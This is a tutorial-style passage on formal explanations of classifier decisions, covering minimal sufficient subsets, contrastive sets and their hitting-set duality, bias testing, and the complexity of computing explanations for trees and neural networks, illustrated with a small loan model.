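# Sufficient and Necessary Explanations of Model Decisions, Minimal Feature Subsets and Shapley Values

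## Two questions about one decision: what was enough, and what was needed

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, such as the columns of a loan application, the pixels of a scan or the words of a review. When the output is one of a fixed list of classes, such as "approve" and "reject", the model is a classifier and its output is a decision. Many classifiers have millions of parameters, and people can seldom work out from reading them why an applicant got a particular answer. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that works on this problem, often pick out a few input features and claim that they account for the decision.

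A claim that certain features explain a model's decision can mean that they were enough, so the decision would have been the same whatever the rest of the input looked like. It can also mean that they were needed, so the decision would have been different without them. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, an overview of methods that prove their explanations correct, Marques-Silva (2022) links the first meaning to the question "Why?" and the second to "Why not?".

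### A loan model with three features

A model with three yes/no features is small enough to check both claims by hand. Feature 1 records whether the applicant is self-employed, feature 2 whether the applicant has high savings, and feature 3 whether the applicant has a high income. The model approves a self-employed applicant on high savings and everyone else on high income. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, it approves when

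(feature 1 and feature 2) or (not feature 1 and feature 3).

Applicant A is self-employed and has both high savings and a high income. A's input is therefore (1, 1, 1), and the model approves. Only seven other inputs exist.

| 1: self-employed | 2: high savings | 3: high income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
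| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | reject |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve (applicant A) |

### Keep only these features

To test whether a set of features is enough, hold those features at the applicant's actual values, run the rest through every combination of values, and watch the decision. If it never changes, the features form a sufficient set. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition for an input *x* and a set of features *S* as

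$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ for every input $z$,

where the left-hand side is the decision on a mixed input that takes the features in *S* from *x* and all the others from *z*.

For applicant A, the subset {1, 2} fixes self-employment and high savings and lets only income vary, which leaves two rows of the table, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The model approves both, so {1, 2} is sufficient. The subset {2, 3} lets only employment vary, which leaves (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The model approves both again, the first because of income and the second because of savings, so {2, 3} is also sufficient. A's approval therefore has two sufficient explanations, and neither is more correct than the other.

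The pair {1, 3} fails the sufficiency test because "self-employed with a high income" describes not only A but also the applicant (1, 0, 1), whom the model rejects. Marques-Silva finds the same fault in popular explanation tools that come without guarantees. In his example, also from lending, the same explanation fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. A set that passes the sufficiency test cannot have this fault.

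The same test applies to inputs other than tables. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies it to scenes in which an autonomous system crashes. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that still produces the crash when the others are removed. Engineers can keep those obstacles and vary the surroundings to generate more scenes with the same failure. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), the features are the steps of a language model's written reasoning, and the aim is to find the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer. Both works delete the remaining parts, so the outcome has to hold under only one replacement, whereas the loan model's decision has to hold under every combination of the remaining features' values.

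### Take these features away

The second test leaves everything outside the set as it is and changes the features inside it. If some change flips the decision, the features form a contrastive set. In the same notation,

$f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x)$ for at least one input $z$.

Lowering A's savings gives (1, 0, 1), which the model rejects, so the set {2} is contrastive on its own. Changing only A's employment gives (0, 1, 1), and changing only A's income gives (1, 1, 0). The model approves both. Changing employment and income together gives (0, 1, 0), which the model rejects, so {1, 3} is a contrastive set even though neither feature flips the decision alone. Exact sufficient sets and contrastive sets determine each other. For example, savings, the only feature that flips the decision by itself, belongs to both sufficient pairs.

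A feature of that kind may be the most important thing to know about a decision. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) discuss a classifier that admits students to an academic programme. It admits an applicant called Luna, who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. Four different sets of three features are each enough to admit her, and all four include the rich hometown. The classifier would have rejected her if her hometown had not been rich and the rest of her application had been the same, so Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased.

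Other decisions have no such feature. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a classifier with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 when at least two of the first three features are 1, and it ignores the fourth. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), any two of the first three features are sufficient, and no single change alters the output. Huang and colleagues call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient subset, which is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The first three features are relevant here, and the fourth is irrelevant.

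When a feature has more than two values, a set of features passes the test if at least one way of changing them reverses the decision. In a second admissions example from Darwiche and Ji, a rejected applicant has an SAT score below 1450, medium grades, a failed essay and a failed interview. High grades and a passed essay would reverse the rejection, but low grades and a passed essay would not. Grades and essay still form a contrastive set because one way of changing them works, but the applicant can't tell from the set which way that is.

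### Minimal sets and smallest sets

The set of all features automatically passes both tests. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) observes that this set is sufficient for any decision, since nothing remains to vary. It is also contrastive for any model that ever gives a different decision. But it is worthless as an explanation, because it just gives the applicant back the whole application.

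A sufficient set is more informative the more features it leaves out. The full set {1, 2, 3} determines the decision for only one input, A's own, while {1, 2} determines it for two. Each yes/no feature left out doubles the number of inputs. In a model with thirty such features, a sufficient set of three would determine the decision for 2²⁷ inputs, more than 134 million. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues report a consensus in the literature that smaller sets are more informative, and the counting argument supports it for any model with yes/no features. Whether people also understand a decision better from a short list is an empirical question.

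The literature defines "small" in two ways. A minimal sufficient subset is no longer sufficient if any feature is dropped. A smallest sufficient subset has the fewest features of any sufficient subset. (Bassan, Huang and Katz call these "subset-minimal" and "cardinally-minimal"; minimal sufficient subsets are also called abductive explanations, prime implicant explanations and sufficient reasons.) A smallest set is always minimal, because if a feature could be dropped, there would be a smaller sufficient set. But a minimal set is not always smallest. In the loan model, both of A's minimal sets have two features, but the rejected student's minimal sets differ in size. The failed essay and the failed interview together guarantee the rejection. The low SAT score, the medium grades and the failed interview also guarantee it, and dropping any of these three loses the guarantee, so this set is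 minimal even though a set of two exists.

To check that a sufficient set is minimal, it is enough to drop one feature at a time and test whether the remaining set is sufficient, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Dropping savings from {1, 2} leaves only self-employment, which is not sufficient because the model rejects (1, 0, 1). Dropping self-employment leaves only savings, which is not sufficient because the model rejects (0, 1, 0). So {1, 2} is minimal, and the same two rejected applicants show that {2, 3} is also minimal.

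When there are several minimal sets, a lender that reports only one of them may mislead the applicant, even though the report is true. Suppose A is told only that self-employment and high savings were enough to get the loan. A might well conclude that taking a salaried job would mean losing it. In fact A would still qualify, because savings and income are also enough.

### Averaging over the missing features

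"Whatever values the others take" is a hard condition to meet, because one odd combination among millions is enough to disqualify a set. Bassan and colleagues note that the exact definitions are often criticized because the sets that pass can be too large to be informative.

A softer approach replaces the guarantee with an average. It needs a reference distribution, the distribution from which values for the removed features come. Hold the features in *S* at their actual values, draw the others from the reference distribution, and average the model's output over the draws. The result is the restricted prediction, which *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines as

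$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,]$,

with the capital letter marking the part of the input that is random.

We count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, hold A's savings at "high", and set each of the other two features by a fair coin toss. Four inputs are then equally likely: (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The model rejects the first and approves the other three, so the restricted prediction, here the approval rate, is 3/4. With no features held, it is the model's average output, 1/2, because the model approves four of the eight possible applicants. Holding savings and either of A's other two features raises it to 1.

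Savings alone fail the exact test of sufficiency, and the 3/4 measures how close they come to passing. That number depends on the probabilities assumed for income and employment. If nine in ten applicants had a high income, and each still had a 50% chance of being employed, it would be 0.95.

The restricted prediction can help answer both questions. A set of features is close to sufficient when holding its values fixed keeps the restricted prediction near the model's actual output. It is close to necessary, in one sense, when averaging it out while holding all other features fixed brings the restricted prediction near the average output. Shapley values, which score features individually, are computed from the same quantity.

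### Four meanings of "necessary"

The vocabulary comes from logic, where *a* is sufficient for *b* if *a* implies *b*, and necessary for *b* if *b* implies *a*. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out that necessity can also be written as "without *a*, no *b*", and that the two versions are equivalent in logic but become different quantities when probabilities replace implications. In the philosophy of causation, J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that causes are at a minimum "Insufficient but Necessary parts of a condition which is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*). A's self-employment fits this description because it is not sufficient alone, {1, 2} is not sufficient without it, and {1, 2} is only one of two sufficient sets.

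Researchers who explain models use "necessary" in at least four ways. Darwiche and Ji define a necessary reason as a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a set necessary if removing it returns the restricted prediction to, or close to, the model's average output. Huang and colleagues call a single feature necessary if it occurs in every minimal sufficient subset. Watson and colleagues define necessity as a conditional probability, the probability that a condition holds given that an input receives a particular decision.

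A's high savings do well on all four definitions. Lowering them flips the decision. Averaging over savings while holding employment and income fixed gives 1/2, the model's average output. High savings belong to both minimal sufficient subsets, and three of the four inputs that the model approves have them, so the conditional probability is 3/4 under fair coins. The definitions give different results for employment and income as a pair. Changing both flips the approval, so {1, 3} is a necessary reason in Darwiche and Ji's sense. Averaging over both leaves the restricted prediction at 3/4, well above 1/2, so the pair fails the test based on averages.

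These ideas have separate names here. A "contrastive set" is a set of features that can flip a decision. An "epsilon-necessary set" is a set of features whose removal returns the restricted prediction to within a tolerance, epsilon, of the average output. "Necessary feature" refers only to a feature found in every minimal sufficient subset.

"Sufficient" is hardly less ambiguous. Darwiche and Ji's sufficient reasons are minimal sufficient subsets of the characteristics the input has. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the same phrase for characteristics that the input lacks and whose presence would lead to a different decision. In that sense, high savings, which the rejected applicant (1, 0, 1) does not have, could be a sufficient reason.

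## How exact sufficient sets and contrastive sets determine each other

A set of features is sufficient exactly when the remaining features are not contrastive, because both tests use the same mixed inputs. The full list of A's minimal contrastive sets is therefore enough to work out every minimal sufficient subset without running the model again, and vice versa.

### "Every" and "at least one"

Under the exact definitions, a set of features is sufficient if and only if the set of all remaining features is not contrastive. A sufficient set has to keep the decision for every input $z$ that supplies the varied features, while a contrastive set needs only one $z$ that flips it. Suppose an auditor holds A's values in a set *S* fixed, varies the other features, and finds an applicant whom the model rejects. Then *S* is not sufficient, and the other features form a contrastive set, because changing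 only them flipped the decision. If no such applicant exists, *S* is sufficient and the other features are not contrastive.

With three features, a table can list every case.

| Held at A's values | Free to vary | Rejected applicant who shares the held values | Held set sufficient? | Free set contrastive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0, 0) | no | yes |
| 1 | 2, 3 | (1, 0, 0) | no | yes |
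| 2 | 1, 3 | (0, 1, 0) | no | yes |
| 3 | 1, 2 | (1, 0, 1) | no | yes |
| 1, 2 | 3 | none exists | yes | no |
| 1, 3 | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | no | yes |
| 2, 3 | 1 | none exists | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | none exists | yes | no |

### Why each list determines the other

Adding features to a contrastive set keeps it contrastive, because the change that flipped the decision can leave the added features unchanged. The features outside *S* are therefore contrastive whenever they include a contrastive set. So *S* is sufficient exactly when no contrastive set lies entirely outside it, that is, when *S* shares at least one feature with every contrastive set.

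Changing the features in a minimal contrastive set can flip the decision, but fixing any one of them prevents that flip. A set of fixed features that guarantees the decision must therefore include at least one feature from every minimal contrastive set.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element stops it from being a hitting set. The minimal sufficient subsets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets.

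The argument also works in the other direction. A set is contrastive exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so the remaining features fail exactly when no sufficient set fits among them, which is to say when every sufficient set shares a feature with the set in question. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient subsets. (If a model gives everyone the same decision, there are no contrastive sets, and the empty set is sufficient.)

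Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality differently in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They started from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which deals with sets of statements that cannot all be true. For applicant A, the statements are "self-employed", "high savings", "high income" and "the model rejects". The first two together contradict the last, but neither does so alone, so they form a minimal sufficient subset. Dropping "high savings" removes every contradiction, since the model does reject (1, 0, 1), so savings form a minimal contrastive set. Reiter's hitting-set result therefore applies to sufficient and contrastive sets, as do the algorithms that computer scientists later built for inconsistent statements. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves the same relation for inputs in which some features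 have no value.

### Both directions for applicant A

A's minimal contrastive sets are {2} and {1, 3}. A hitting set must contain savings, the only member of {2}, and employment or income. The minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which are exactly A's minimal sufficient subsets.

Savings (2) is in both {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so it hits both sets by itself. A hitting set without savings must contain employment (1) to hit the first and income (3) to hit the second. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {2} and {1, 3} again.

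The two lists can differ in length. The rejected student from the previous section has two minimal sufficient subsets. One contains the essay and interview, and the other contains the SAT score, grades and interview. The minimal hitting sets of these two are the interview alone, the SAT score with the essay, and the grades with the essay. Darwiche and Ji derive the same three contrastive sets directly from the model. In the other direction, the essay and interview hit all three contrastive sets, and no single feature does. A hitting set with the fewest features is a smallest sufficient subset, so the duality can be used to find smallest sets as well as minimal ones.

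### One formula for all the reasons

Marques-Silva traces this research to two teams that started independently, which helps explain why the same sets have several names. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced minimal sufficient subsets in 2018 as "PI explanations", short for prime implicant. An implicant is a combination of feature values that guarantees a decision, and it is prime if removing any value breaks the guarantee. Approval in the loan model has three prime implicants: self-employed with high savings, not self-employed with high income, and high savings with high income. A matches the first and the third. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva called such sets "abductive explanations" in 2019, after a method for computing them.

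Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, chose the name "sufficient reasons" and joined all the sufficient reasons for a decision into one formula, the complete reason. A's complete reason is

(self-employed and high savings) or (high savings and high income).

Taking out the common factor gives an equivalent formula:

high savings and (self-employed or high income).

The first version lists A's minimal sufficient subsets, and the second lists the minimal contrastive sets, {2} and {1, 3}. Darwiche and Ji proved in 2022 that this holds in general, and they named the parts of the second version "necessary reasons". The complete reason for admitting Luna, the student from the rich hometown, shows the pattern with more features:

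rich hometown, and (exam or grades), and (exam or work experience), and (applied before or grades or work experience).

Its four parts are her four minimal contrastive sets. Multiplying them out and deleting redundant combinations gives her four sufficient sets of three features.

In the earlier work, Darwiche and Hirth used "necessary reason" differently, for the set of features that occur in every sufficient reason, provided that this set is itself sufficient. Applicant A has two necessary reasons in the 2022 sense but none in the earlier sense, because savings are the only feature in both of A's sufficient reasons and don't guarantee approval on their own.

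The complete reason also distinguishes applicants who get the same decision on different grounds. The model approves (0, 0, 1), an employee with low savings and a high income, but this applicant does not satisfy A's complete reason. This applicant's only minimal sufficient subset is "not self-employed, high income", which does not apply to A because A is self-employed.

The formula that defines a model may not include all of these reasons. The loan model's rule has one clause for the self-employed and one for everyone else, and neither contains the pair "high savings, high income". Darwiche and Hirth use the same function, with different variable names, to show a fault in an earlier algorithm. That algorithm searched for enough prime implicants to reproduce the model. The rule's two clauses are already enough to do this, so the algorithm could miss {2, 3}.

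### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset. Marques-Silva and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) both point out that the relevant features are exactly those that appear in at least one minimal contrastive set. Dropping a feature from a minimal sufficient subset leaves some minimal contrastive set unhit, and that set must contain the dropped feature because nothing else was removed. The same argument with the two kinds of set exchanged proves the converse. All three of A's features are relevant, because each appears in {1, 2} or {2, 3}, and also in {2} or {1, 3}. An irrelevant feature appears in no minimal set of either kind, and some researchers use this to test Shapley scores.

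A necessary feature occurs in every minimal sufficient subset, so it hits all of them by itself. The necessary features are therefore exactly those that form a contrastive set on their own. For A, the only such feature is savings. Even a partial list of contrastive sets can be useful, because the feature in any one-feature set on the list is necessary.

Ignatiev and colleagues used this to find out what an image classifier relied on. They trained a model to tell genuine handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For a genuine 6, they found many contrastive sets consisting of a single pixel near the edge of the image. Changing one such pixel was enough to reverse the model's decision. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there and genuine images seldom did, so the model had learned to detect a flaw in the image generator.

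Changing two necessary features at once may not flip the decision, even when changing either one alone can. Darwiche and Hirth give a classifier with three binary features that outputs 1 when the third is 1 and the first two are equal. For the input (1, 1, 1), every feature is necessary. Changing either of the first two alone gives 0, but changing both keeps them equal, so the output stays 1. The first two features still form a contrastive set, because the definition doesn't require every feature in the set to change. The set isn't minimal, because either feature is contrastive on its own.

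### How many minimal sets there can be

A decision can have far more minimal sets than anyone could read. For example, a model might use forty yes/no features arranged in twenty pairs and approve anyone with at least one "yes" in every pair. For an applicant with forty yeses, flipping the decision requires changing both features of some pair, so there are twenty minimal contrastive sets. A minimal sufficient subset takes one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, more than a million. If the model instead approves anyone with two yeses in at least one pair, the same applicant has twenty minimal sufficient subsets and 2²⁰ minimal contrastive sets.

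A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time. Darwiche and Ji prove that a tree's decision has at most as many minimal contrastive sets as the tree has endpoints with a different decision, which keeps the list short. The loan model is a tree that tests employment first and then savings or income, and two of its endpoints are rejections. One is for self-employed applicants with low savings. A differs from them only in savings, which gives {2}. The other is for employees with low income. A differs from them in employment and income, which gives {1, 3}. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) uses the same comparison to compute all minimal contrastive sets for a tree with yes/no features in polynomial time, and shows that this is not possible for minimal sufficient sets.

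The duality is useful in practice, even though finding a smallest hitting set is itself hard. For neural networks, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that it is often more efficient to find contrastive sets first and then compute their hitting sets than to search for smallest sufficient subsets directly.

Ignatiev and colleagues trained ensembles of decision trees on six public datasets and listed every minimal sufficient subset and every minimal contrastive set for each input. On data about lending, an input had on average 1.8 sufficient subsets and 2.0 contrastive sets. On the German credit data, it had 59.2 and 66.8. Contrastive sets were more numerous on all six datasets but smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for sufficient subsets. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may prefer contrastive sets because they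 are smaller, though the experiment involved no users.

A typical credit decision has 59 sufficient subsets, so a tool that displays only one omits the other 58, and the choice of which one to display may be arbitrary. The necessary features are a safer short summary because they belong to all 59 subsets, but a decision may have no necessary features.

### Testing for reliance on a protected feature

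A single set can give the wrong impression of whether a decision was fair. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature protected if the decision should not depend on it, and give gender, ethnicity and zip code as examples. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter it.

In the terms used here, a decision is biased if the protected features form a contrastive set. By the duality, a decision is therefore biased exactly when every minimal sufficient subset contains at least one protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth proved this without using contrastive sets.

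A decision is biased if every minimal sufficient subset contains a protected feature, even if that feature differs between subsets. One of their classifiers admits students who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, they are male, or they come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His minimal sufficient subsets are "good grades, male" and "good grades, rich hometown". Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. Changing only his sex or only his hometown leaves him admitted because the other feature still qualifies him, so an audit that changed one protected feature at a time would miss the bias. Changing both would reverse the decision, since the classifier rejects a woman with the same grades and exam result who does not come from a rich hometown.

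An unbiased decision can also show that a classifier is biased. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. "Good grades, passed the exam" is enough to admit her, so changing her protected features would not change the decision. Her other sufficient subset is "good grades, rich hometown". This set is minimal, so good grades alone are not enough, and the classifier must reject some applicant who has them. If that applicant came from a rich hometown instead, the classifier would admit them, so changing only a protected feature changes the decision.

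If self-employment were a protected feature, the loan model would fail the test as a whole, but the decision on applicant A would pass. A's subset {2, 3} contains no protected feature, so changing A's employment doesn't affect the decision. The model fails because of the subset {1, 2}, which includes self-employment and leads to the applicants (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). They differ only in employment, but the model approves the first and rejects the second. An algorithm that misses {2, 3}, as the earlier one could, would lead an auditor to call A's approval biased.

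Listing every set can be impractical, so *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) recommends running the test on the complete reason, which can stay compact even when the list is very long. Even if no protected feature appears in the reasons for one decision, the classifier may still be biased on another. The test also covers only the features that someone has marked as protected, so a model that uses zip code as a stand-in for ethnicity will pass if zip code is not marked.

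### More than two classes and more than two values

The duality covers changes to any different decision. With three or more classes, a person may instead want to know why the model did not choose one specific class. Darwiche and Ji give a tree with two features, X and Y, and three classes. The input is in class 2. Changing X moves it to class 1, and changing Y moves it to class 3, so guaranteeing class 2 requires holding both features fixed. The question "why not class 3?" has only one contrastive set, {Y}, but holding Y fixed does not guarantee class 2. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to the general question of why the model chose this class rather than any other. Merging classes 1 and 2 into "not class 3" restores the duality, because holding Y fixed does guarantee "not class 3".

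When features have more than two values, there is disagreement about what "necessary" should mean. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, by Amgoud and Cooper, sets out nine properties that one might want from explanations of how a decision could change, and arrives at two basic forms of explanation. A necessary reason consists of characteristics the input has and whose absence would alter the decision, such as A's high savings. A sufficient reason, in their sense, consists of characteristics the input lacks and whose presence would alter the decision. Low savings would be enough for the model to reject A, while low savings together with low income would be enough for it to reject anyone. Amgoud and Cooper divide the two forms into five types and find that nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding type, in which the new values change the decision for this input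 but perhaps not for others.

Their necessary reasons for a single input are stricter than contrastive sets, because every way of changing all the features in the set has to alter the decision. For yes/no features, both definitions give the same minimal sets, since each feature can change in only one way. They differ for the rejected student, whose grades and essay form a minimal contrastive set even though not every change to them reverses the rejection. Amgoud and Cooper object that such a set is of no use to a person because it shows only that some change would work, not which one. Darwiche and Ji had already described this case and defend the word "necessary" on other grounds. With low grades and a passed essay, the student is still rejected, but for a different reason, because the low SAT score and failed interview that both applications share do not guarantee rejection by themselves.

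Under the stricter definition, some decisions have no necessary reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer, use only characteristics of the input, and guarantee that every change to them alters the decision. Minimal contrastive sets, by comparison, exist for every decision of a model that has more than one possible output. The duality also fails under the stricter definition. The student's minimal necessary reasons are then the interview alone and the SAT score with the essay. The interview and SAT score together include a feature from each of these reasons, yet holding those two features fixed does not guarantee the rejection.

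## How minimal sufficient subsets are computed and what that costs

A decision can have too many minimal sufficient subsets to list, so most tools compute only one. They usually use the deletion algorithm, which starts with all features fixed at their actual values and tries to let them vary one at a time, checking whether the remaining fixed features still guarantee the decision. The algorithm needs only one check per feature, but for a neural network each check can take so long that exact methods work only on very small networks.

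### Freeing one feature at a time

The algorithm goes through the features in a fixed order. For each feature, it checks whether the decision could change if this feature were free to vary along with those already freed. If so, it keeps the feature at its actual value; otherwise, it frees the feature. The features it has kept form a minimal sufficient subset.

Here are two runs on applicant A, in opposite orders.

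| Order | Feature tested | Other features still held | Rejected applicant who shares them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1: self-employed | 2, 3 | none exists | free |
| | 2: high savings | 3 | (1, 0, 1) | keep |
| | 3: high income | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | keep |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3: high income | 1, 2 | none exists | free |
| | 2: high savings | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | keep |
| | 1: self-employed | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | keep |

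The order 1, 2, 3 gives {2, 3}, and the order 3, 2, 1 gives {1, 2}. Savings are a necessary feature, so the algorithm keeps them in any order. It frees whichever of employment and income it tests first. A lender could therefore give A a different explanation just by rearranging the columns of its table.

The final set is minimal because dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee. In the first run, for example, the algorithm keeps savings because (1, 0, 1), an applicant with the same income as A, is rejected. After that, the algorithm can only free more features, so this applicant still matches A on every other feature in the final set and would be a counterexample if savings were dropped. The same reasoning applies to every feature the algorithm keeps.

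The result may still be larger than necessary, because the algorithm never returns a freed feature to the set. The rejected student in Darwiche and Ji's example has one minimal set of two features (essay and interview) and one of three (SAT score, grades and interview). If the algorithm tests the essay before both the SAT score and the grades, it frees the essay and ends with the set of three. In any other order, it ends with the set of two.

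Some order always leads to a smallest set, because the algorithm will free every feature outside that set if it tests those features first. But choosing this order requires knowing that set in advance. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, see the same circularity in existing tools, which need feature importances to choose a good order, even though the explanation is supposed to reveal those importances.

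### What one question costs

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so an algorithm can check whether a subset of features is sufficient by looking through a table of them. Thirty yes/no features would need a table of more than a billion rows, and features such as income in dollars have no finite table. In these cases, the algorithm has to prove that the decision stays the same for every input that keeps the subset's values fixed.

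Decision trees make this proof easy. A set is sufficient if the values held fixed rule out every endpoint with a different decision. In the loan model, one rejection endpoint requires low savings and the other requires low income, so holding A's savings and income fixed rules out both. A computer can check the endpoints one by one, and the whole deletion algorithm runs quickly.

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. In the networks discussed here, a neuron typically multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) and *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) both build on a method that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published in 2019. The method represents each neuron with a few linear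 inequalities and a yes/no variable for whether the neuron's sum is negative. It then adds the values of the features being held fixed and the condition that the network predicts a different class.

A solver searches for numbers that satisfy all these constraints. If it finds some, they describe an input that changes the decision, and the algorithm keeps the feature. If it proves that there are none, the algorithm frees the feature. Each such check is called a verification query. These queries can be hard because the yes/no variables in a network with 64 neurons have up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a solver can often, but not always, rule out many at once.

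### Checking a set and finding the smallest one

A problem is polynomial if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Computer scientists usually treat such problems as manageable. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

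Verification queries for neural networks are NP-hard. A set is not sufficient if the network rejects even one applicant who shares A's values for the features in the set. Running the network once confirms a rejection, but finding such an applicant or proving that none exists is hard.

Finding a smallest sufficient subset is harder than checking one. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved the main results in 2020, and Bassan, Huang and Katz summarize them. The table also shows how much computation it takes to check a set and to run the deletion algorithm.

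| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | polynomial | one NP-hard query |
| Find a minimal sufficient subset | polynomial | one NP-hard query per feature |
| Find a smallest sufficient subset | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Find a smallest contrastive set | polynomial | NP-hard |

For trees, checking any one candidate subset is easy, but there are too many to check them all. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets. The duality from the previous section doesn't remove this difficulty, because finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general.

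For neural networks, checking whether a candidate set is sufficient is also NP-hard. The class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-P") contains problems of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some condition holds?" Here the choice is a small set of features, and the response is any combination of values for the others. Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are at least as hard as all NP problems, and most researchers believe they are harder.

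Contrastive sets are easier to compute because one example is enough to prove that a set is contrastive. For a tree, comparing the applicant with each endpoint, as in the previous section, gives all the minimal contrastive sets in polynomial time, including the smallest. For a network, the problem is to determine whether changing a small set of features can flip the decision. A single run of the network can confirm a correct guess of the features and their new values.

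These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do better on particular models. Hardness results for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, are similar to those for neural networks. For a linear model with yes/no features, an algorithm can find a smallest sufficient subset in polynomial time. Weakening the guarantee to a probability makes the search harder, even for single decision trees.

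### Exact answers for small networks

Gomes and colleagues avoid some verification queries by calculating with ranges instead of single values. In one of their examples, a network has two inputs, 0.7 and 0.2. One neuron adds them to get 0.9, and another subtracts the second from the first to get 0.5. The score for class 1 is the sum of these results, 1.4, and the score for class 2 is their difference, 0.4, so the network chooses class 1.

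To test whether the second input can be free, the algorithm lets it take any value in its range, from 0.2 to 0.5. The first neuron's output then lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and the second neuron's between 0.2 and 0.5. The score for class 1 is at least 1.1, and the score for class 2 is at most 1.0. Class 1 always has the higher score, so the algorithm can free the second input without calling the solver.

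The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones. The calculated range for the class 1 score is 1.1 to 1.7, but the score is always 1.4, because raising the second input raises one neuron by as much as it lowers the other. Wide ranges can fail to show that a feature is safe to free, but they never lead the algorithm to free one wrongly. When the ranges of the two scores overlap, Gomes and colleagues still call the solver. They first use the ranges to simplify its constraints, since a neuron whose sum can't change sign no longer needs a yes/no variable.

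They tested this on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, using a network with six layers of eight neurons. Explaining twenty images took 2,513 seconds, compared with 9,171 for the 2019 method, or about two minutes per image instead of nearly eight. Time spent in the solver fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so nearly all the remaining time went to other work, such as calculating ranges and rewriting constraints. On a four-layer network with eight neurons per layer, this extra work took longer than the solver time it saved, and the total rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds.

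Queiroz and colleagues split a feature's range in half and query the solver on each half. The decision holds over the full range exactly when it holds over both halves. More neurons have a known sign within each half, so each query is simpler, but there are more queries. Splitting three features produces eight regions. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features and a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, splitting three features cut the total time from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds. On hepatitis data, the same change raised the total time from 463 to 626 seconds. Splitting never helped for networks with two hidden layers.

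In their experiments without splitting, running time also grew quickly with depth. On one dataset with 14 features, the total was 32 seconds for two hidden layers, 150 for three and 6,156 for four, about 190 times as long as for two. Both methods speed up the deletion algorithm without changing which set it returns.

### Sufficient only within a small region

To handle larger networks, researchers usually restrict how far the free features can move. Each one can take only values within some distance *r* of its actual value. The condition becomes

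$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ for every $z$ with $|z_i - x_i| \le r$ for all features $i$.

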